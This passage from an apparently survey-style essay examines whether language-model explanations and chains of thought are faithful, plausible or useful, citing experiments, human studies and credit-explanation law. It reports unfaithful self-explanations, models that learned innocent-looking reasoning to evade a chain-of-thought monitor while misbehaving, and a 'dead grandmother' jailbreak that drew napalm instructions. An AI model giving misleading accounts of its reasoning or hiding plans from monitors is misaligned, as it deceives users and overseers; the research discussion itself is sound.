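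| Llama's chain of thought | 24.0 | 17.9 |

Length can't explain the difference between Llama's post-hoc explanations, which averaged 26 words, and its chains of thought, which averaged 31. The advantage of the chains of thought also held with both observers, while most of the template's gain did not.

But the chain of thought may have helped for reasons unrelated to Llama. GPT-5 mini's predictions of Llama's answers still improved by 19.0 points when it was given Mistral's chain of thought, and by 22.8 points with Qwen's. Using Llama's chains to predict the other two models' answers gave an average gain of 18.2 points. Most of the useful information was therefore not specific to the model being explained.

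Much of it was probably information about the passage. The observer's prompt, as printed, contains the two questions and Llama's first answer but not the passage, so any text that cites the passage supplies missing facts. In one example, the observer first guessed that the "Office of Eastern Medicine" dated from 1890. After reading in the chain of thought that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that Llama would decline to answer. Even a randomly chosen sentence from the passage produced a gain of 4.5 points, more than Llama's post-hoc explanation did.

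The prompts differed in the detail they requested as well as in the order of the text. The chain-of-thought prompt told the model to cite evidence step by step, while the post-hoc prompt asked for one to three concise sentences. The extra evidence could account for some of the gap.

Hong and Roth also trained a smaller model to imitate each model's answers, with and without that model's explanations as extra training material. For Llama, chains of thought improved the imitation by 15.3 points and post-hoc explanations by 0.5. For Mistral, post-hoc explanations helped slightly more than chains of thought (4.3 points against 3.3). These results don't establish that reasoning written before an answer is generally more faithful than an explanation written after it.

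### Reasons for a separate category

One argument for studying post-hoc explanations separately is that researchers can't delete them from the input. Sun notes that this distinguishes them from highlighted words. It also distinguishes them from a chain of thought, which researchers can cut from the context before the model answers. The difference is partly one of convenience, because researchers can still change the facts that a post-hoc explanation cites.

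A stronger argument is that a post-hoc explanation has no causal role to measure, because the model generates it after the answer. Lanham's tests would give every such explanation a score of zero, including an accurate one, so the score would not measure the explanation's quality. Some chains of thought also score close to zero, but in their case the score is a finding about a particular model and task.

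Developers can also add post-hoc explanations to any finished model, even one that cannot write. They can prompt a finished language model to reason before it answers, but this may change the answers. In Cox and colleagues' experiments, asking for reasoning raised one Gemma model's accuracy on logic from 65.4% to 89.6% and lowered a Qwen model's accuracy on anachronisms from 77.6% to 67.2%. A hospital that added reasoning to a heart model it had already tested would have to test it again. If it instead requested an explanation in a separate step after each answer, the answers would stay the same.

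A weaker argument for distinguishing post-hoc explanations from chains of thought is that a post-hoc explanation concerns a single case. This sets it apart from a global description of the model, but a chain of thought about the heart patient also concerns only him.

### One notion of faithfulness for both

Mayne and colleagues judge a text only by whether it helps someone predict the model's other answers, regardless of whether the model wrote it before or after its answer. This is reasonable for a doctor who wants to predict the model's next answer, because the doctor doesn't need to know whether the text influenced the last one.

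Barez and colleagues also use one set of criteria, but theirs suits only reasoning. They call a chain of thought faithful if it is sound, causally relevant and complete. A statement is causally relevant only if replacing it with its opposite changes the answer, a condition that no post-hoc explanation can meet.

Another problem with requiring soundness is that it combines the quality of the model's reasoning with the accuracy of the report, which Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness keeps separate. The explanation "The patient is between 40 and 50, and that alone produced the answer" could accurately report a bad decision, but it would fail this definition because the reasoning is medically poor.

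*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the choice of a faithfulness measure should depend on what the explanation is about, what the rules require it to disclose, and what the disclosure is for. Its main example is the notice that tells a loan applicant why a lender refused credit, written with a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. The applicant needs to know what counted against the application, while an engineer who wants to shorten a model's reasoning to save money needs to know whether the answers depend on that reasoning.

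The concept of explanatory faithfulness can therefore apply to both kinds of text, with the additional property that an answer can depend on a chain of thought. Evidence about the two still needs to be kept separate. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with features that resembled a lookup table, but when asked how it got the answer, it described the usual method of carrying digits. Barez and colleagues list this case among the failures of chains of thought, but the description came after the answer, so it is a failed post-hoc explanation.

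### Reasoning as an explanation and as a warning

Barez and colleagues object to researchers who treat a chain of thought as an explanation without checking it. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought did so, including 16 of 42 on medicine and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. Their evidence includes Turpin and colleagues' finding that models follow biases they don't mention, and cases in which a model corrects an error in its reasoning without saying so. In a typical case, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 and then uses the correct value, 13, which something other than the written steps must have produced.

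They conclude that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for interpretability and recommend testing whether its steps affect the answer. They also acknowledge the view that an unfaithful text can be useful. A model might copy a diagnosis from a similar case in its training data and justify it with textbook medicine, which a doctor could check. This helps the doctor judge the diagnosis, but not predict whether the model will be right about a less familiar patient.

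Other researchers value reasoning traces for monitoring, in which a person or another model reads them for signs of harmful plans. Cox and colleagues note that ordinary language is far easier to audit than activations. Monitoring does not require a full explanation, because a trace that omits many influences can still reveal a plan, particularly on a task the model cannot do without writing out its steps. The failures that Barez and colleagues collect are therefore good evidence that a harmless-looking trace does not prove safety, but weaker evidence against using traces to detect harmful plans.

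A post-hoc explanation is less informative to a monitor than reasoning written before the answer, because the model has already answered and doesn't need the text to carry out a plan. Training also poses different risks. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which the reward penalised reasoning that a monitor found suspicious, and the models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave. Rewarding post-hoc explanations for accuracy, as Cheah and colleagues did, doesn't directly train models to disguise their reasoning, but it could still affect that reasoning because the same weights produce both texts.

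## Plausibility, trust and the decisions of readers

Someone who asks why the heart patient got his result usually sees only the written explanation. Without access to the model, they cannot alter the input or look at activations, so they have to judge the explanation by whether it sounds right.

### Measuring plausibility

The cheapest measure of plausibility counts the words that an explanation shares with one written by a person. BLEU and ROUGE, scores originally designed for machine translation and summaries, work this way. Suppose a cardiologist wrote "The flat ST segment suggests poor blood supply to the heart", and two explainers produced these sentences:

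| Explanation | Words shared | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The flat ST segment suggests good blood supply to the heart. | 10 of 11 | 0.91 |
| The ECG trace points to reduced circulation in the cardiac muscle. | 3 of 11 | 0.27 |

The sentence about good blood supply contradicts the cardiologist and scores 0.91. The sentence about reduced circulation agrees with the cardiologist but shares only "the", twice, and "to" with the cardiologist's wording. Counting longer runs of words would not help, because the contradictory sentence also copies the phrase "blood supply to the heart".

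For highlighted words, researchers can correct the overlap for chance. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, compared the words that people and four open models highlighted, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of words on which the two agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If a person and a model each highlight four words out of 20 and have two in common, they agree on 80% of the words, mostly because neither highlighted them. Chance would give 68%, so kappa is only 0.375. On English film reviews, kappa between the models and people was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. On claims about climate change it was between 0.12 and 0.24, but kappa between the human annotators themselves averaged only 0.36.

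Researchers can also ask people to rate explanations, which doesn't require a reference text. But raters often disagree, as Chen and colleagues' annotators did, and a highly rated explanation may not affect what its readers do. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, describe earlier results for XAIstories, which turns SHAP scores into narratives. Lay users found the narratives more convincing than the scores alone in 93% of cases and understood the model better, but this did not change whether their decisions agreed with the model's.

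Language models increasingly rate these explanations. In G-Eval, a judge model is given criteria and works through evaluation steps before it scores a text. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) lists three known biases of such judges. They can favour a text for its position in the prompt, for its length, or because a model from their own family wrote it. To counter these biases, researchers can swap the order of the texts, limit their length and use judges from several families. Model judges also match human ratings better on broad qualities than on checks of numbers, so they may miss a wrong SHAP value in a well-written narrative.

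### When plausibility and faithfulness come apart

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) argues that the usual training of language models favours plausible explanations. Models first learn to imitate human text, and developers then reward the responses that human evaluators prefer.

Agarwal and colleagues imagine a model that predicts epilepsy from medical records. The model bases a prediction on the day of the week of the appointment, but its explanation cites the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin level, so a doctor accepts the prediction. In other settings, plausibility matters more than faithfulness. A student who asks for the value of 5! learns more from "5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120" than from an accurate report that the model had memorised the answer.

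The paper offers arguments and examples rather than an experiment, and one of its examples gives only weak support for its conclusion. GPT-3.5 refused a request for instructions to make napalm and named "produce" and "napalm" as the important words, but it complied when the user put the request into a story about a dead grandmother. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusal had not depended on the chemical. However, the word "napalm" could have caused the refusal, and the story could have outweighed it in the second request. The paper also proposes fine-tuning on curated explanations that show correct reasoning, which has the same weakness as e-SNLI because it rewards explanations that resemble good human reasons.

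Two studies provide firmer support. Chen and colleagues found almost no link between how plausible explanations seemed and how well they predicted a model's other answers. Matton and colleagues found that, on one medical question, Claude's explanations never cited the clinical finding that most influenced its answers.

A plausible explanation can also be faithful. Brandl and Eberle asked models to highlight the words behind their correct answers, then masked those words and measured how far the answer's probability fell. They did the same with words that people had highlighted and words that attribution methods had scored highly. The models' highlights were at least as faithful as the human ones, and better than the attributions at finding the first few words that mattered. The attribution methods often gave their highest scores to formatting, such as the marker that opens a text. The network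 needs such markers for internal processing, but they don't help a reader understand why a film review is negative.

However, the test favoured the human and self-chosen highlights. These had no ranking, so the researchers masked the words in the order that had the largest effect, whereas they masked the words from the attributions in the order the attributions ranked them. Masking the self-chosen words in random order had a smaller effect. The comparison therefore shows that self-chosen highlights contain influential words, but it does not show that a model can rank them.

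Yeo and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge plausibility and found that it rose with their Causal Faithfulness score, though they warn that the sample was small. The pattern came from comparing models, and larger models trained to follow instructions tended to do better on both measures. It therefore doesn't show that the more plausible of two explanations from the same model is the more faithful one.

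### Persuasion and better judgment

Even an explanation that is both plausible and faithful might not help anyone decide. Sun therefore treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps users achieve their goals, as a third property. In a typical experiment, people see a case and an AI's advice, then make their own decision. If there are only two options, their accuracy is

accuracy = p · f + (1 − p) · r

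where p is the share of cases in which the advice is right, f is the share of right advice that people follow, and r is the share of wrong advice that they reject. An explanation that helps people recognise errors should raise r without lowering f. One that merely persuades them will raise f and lower r. If it makes them follow all advice 10 percentage points more often, accuracy changes by

0.10 · p − 0.10 · (1 − p) = 0.10 · (2p − 1)

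When the advice is right 75% of the time, this raises accuracy by five points, even though nobody has become better at noticing errors. The gain is zero when the advice is right half the time. If an experiment reports only accuracy, persuasion can therefore be mistaken for better judgment.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations let people and an AI do better together than either could alone. They listed eight earlier studies of people making decisions with an AI that explained itself, and in all eight the AI alone did better than the people it assisted. In one study, people spotted deceptive hotel reviews 51% of the time unaided and 75% with help, while the AI alone scored 87%. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

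The study recruited 1,626 people, which left about 100 per condition after screening. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation of the AI's top answer, of its top two answers, or of the second answer only when the AI was unsure.

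Seeing the AI's answer and confidence made people more accurate on all three tasks (beer reviews, book reviews and LSAT questions), but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with confidence alone and 88% with an explanation of the top answer, a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations (p = 0.24). On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the top answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanation helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those errors.

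Only the LSAT explanations were sentences; those for the reviews were highlighted words. One of the researchers wrote the LSAT explanations with the help of a test preparation book, including a supporting argument for each wrong choice. They were written to be plausible and had no connection to the model's computation. The result is good evidence of how people respond to convincing reasons, but it does not show how they would respond to faithful ones.

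People also liked the explanations more than the results justified. On the LSAT, 63% of those who saw the adaptive explanations found the AI's assistance helpful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

Marusich and colleagues ran a similar test with explanations that a language model wrote after giving its answer. They assigned 320 people to eight groups of 40. Half of the groups predicted whether a person earned above a threshold, and the other half whether a student would pass a course. People saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The type of explanation accounted for about 1% of the variation in accuracy (p = 0.44) and 3% of the variation in how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03). Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong predictions. Exploratory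 analyses suggested that the more persuasive texts made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2026 study, participants answered once after seeing the AI's prediction and again after seeing the explanation. Their accuracy stayed at 33.7% when the AI was wrong and fell from 64.8% to 62.0% when it was right.

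### Readers who can check the sources

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), people could check the explanation against source documents. The 208 participants each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw a language model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two source documents that they could click to open. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

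One group of 70 also saw explanations of the model's uncertainty, made with the CLUE method. A group of 69 saw explanations of the verdict, and another 69 saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty.

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Opened all documents | 55% | 57% | 83% |

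The differences in how the groups used the verdicts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.164) and did not depend on whether the verdict was right. The verdict's correctness had a large effect, with an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.50, where about 0.14 already counts as large.

Participants said they used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions and the explanations in 51.8%. Those who trusted the system more tended to use the explanations more (correlation 0.26) and the documents less (−0.29).

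Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence let people judge the verdicts well with any type of explanation. That is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without the documents. Explanations also seem to have replaced some reading. People who saw one were less likely to open every document, by 0.62 standard deviations for uncertainty explanations and 0.58 for verdict explanations. This did no measurable harm here, but it could if an explanation misreported a document the reader had not opened.

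The heart patient's doctor could likewise check an explanation against the ECG, but this would not reveal that the model had relied on the patient's age.

### A placebo test with language models as readers

Lukassen and colleagues tested whether highly rated explanations are useful, using language models in place of people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations, based on SHAP scores, of a model's weekly forecasts of one French household's electricity use. The same two language models then acted as the readers and made 2,730 judgments, so the results are at most weak evidence of how human readers would behave.

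| Task | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, with a placebo group | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes with altered inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate an error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a forecast from corrupted inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

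None of the differences in the first four rows is statistically significant, but the margins of error are too wide to rule out a modest benefit. Without the text, the readers in the first two rows had the same information and still scored 41.7% in one experiment and 45.0% in the other.

Readers in the placebo group received an explanation of a different week's forecast, and their accuracy was 45.8%. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without a text, 3.95 with the real text and 3.90 with the placebo. The difference between the real text and the placebo was not significant, which suggests that the presence of a text mattered more than its content. But the evidence that a text raises confidence is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. The increase with the placebo was not quite significant (p = 0.051), and in the other experiments, adding the text to the same numbers did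 not significantly raise average confidence.

The clearest result is the harm in the last row, where the explanations made readers half as likely to flag the forecast. The researchers had replaced the household's past consumption with values that were wrong for the season, such as very low use in winter, and the explanations described the SHAP scores for these inputs as if nothing were unusual. On normal inputs, the explanations raised the share of forecasts that readers correctly called reliable from 95.0% to 98.3%. The explanations therefore made readers more inclined to call any forecast reliable. They may well have reported the scores accurately, so even a faithful explanation can reassure readers when the input is bad.

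### Human studies that found a benefit

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Some also saw a short written explanation, which raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points (p = 0.025, one-sided).

People who saw explanations followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% without explanations. They rejected wrong advice about as often, at 37.7% compared with 40.0%. By the formula above, the gain is 0.75 · 4.7 − 0.25 · 2.3, or about 2.9 points. If the advice had been right only half the time, the same changes would have produced a gain of 1.2 points. Anyone who followed all the advice would have scored 75%, well above the best group's 66.9%.

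Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants separate assessments based on the car's photos and on its specifications. These participants followed the overall advice more often when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right.

A larger benefit appeared among experts. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The group with step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 points more accurate than the group without AI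 and 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). The group that saw five possible diagnoses was not significantly more accurate than the group without AI.

However, the helpful text was a chain of thought, and GPT-4 diagnosed more cases correctly when it wrote one (80%, compared with 75%). Some of the radiologists' gain may therefore have come from better advice. Radiologists still did better with the chain of thought in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But the format had no significant effect on the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison excludes cases in which AI support made a larger difference.

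They also suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors, but the data support this only in comparison with the list of five. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice in 80.0% of cases with the list, 30.4% with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with little or no explanation.

Whether explanations help may also depend on what readers already know. In two experiments reanalysed in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), explanations reliably improved decisions about deceptive texts, which people find hard to recognise. They hardly helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they provided little information that readers lacked. On this account, telling a cardiologist that a flat ST segment is a warning sign should change little, but pointing out an overlooked finding could help even if the model had not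 used it.

### Legal duties to give reasons

Some laws require reasons for individual decisions, whether or not the reasons help anyone decide. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives rejected loan applicants a right to the specific principal reasons. Under the official commentary, these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender must disclose a reason even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. A convincing explanation that named the wrong factors would therefore violate the rule, which puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility.

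In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice reached a similar position in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that EU data protection law entitles people in such cases to an explanation, in a form they can understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula does not meet this requirement, but the court suggested that an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result could. This is a counterfactual explanation, so a regulator with access to the model could test it.

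Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation when a decision that relies on certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article does not specify how to test whether it is accurate. Under the Act's 2024 text, the article applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, so this date may have changed.

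A plausible but unfaithful explanation should fail the American and European credit rules, and it probably would not be a meaningful account of a decision under Article 86. In practice, its unfaithfulness could still go unnoticed, because an applicant sees one letter about one decision and cannot rerun the model. For example, employees could not have told from GPT-4o mini's explanations of the promotion decisions that it had reversed the effect of their work experience.
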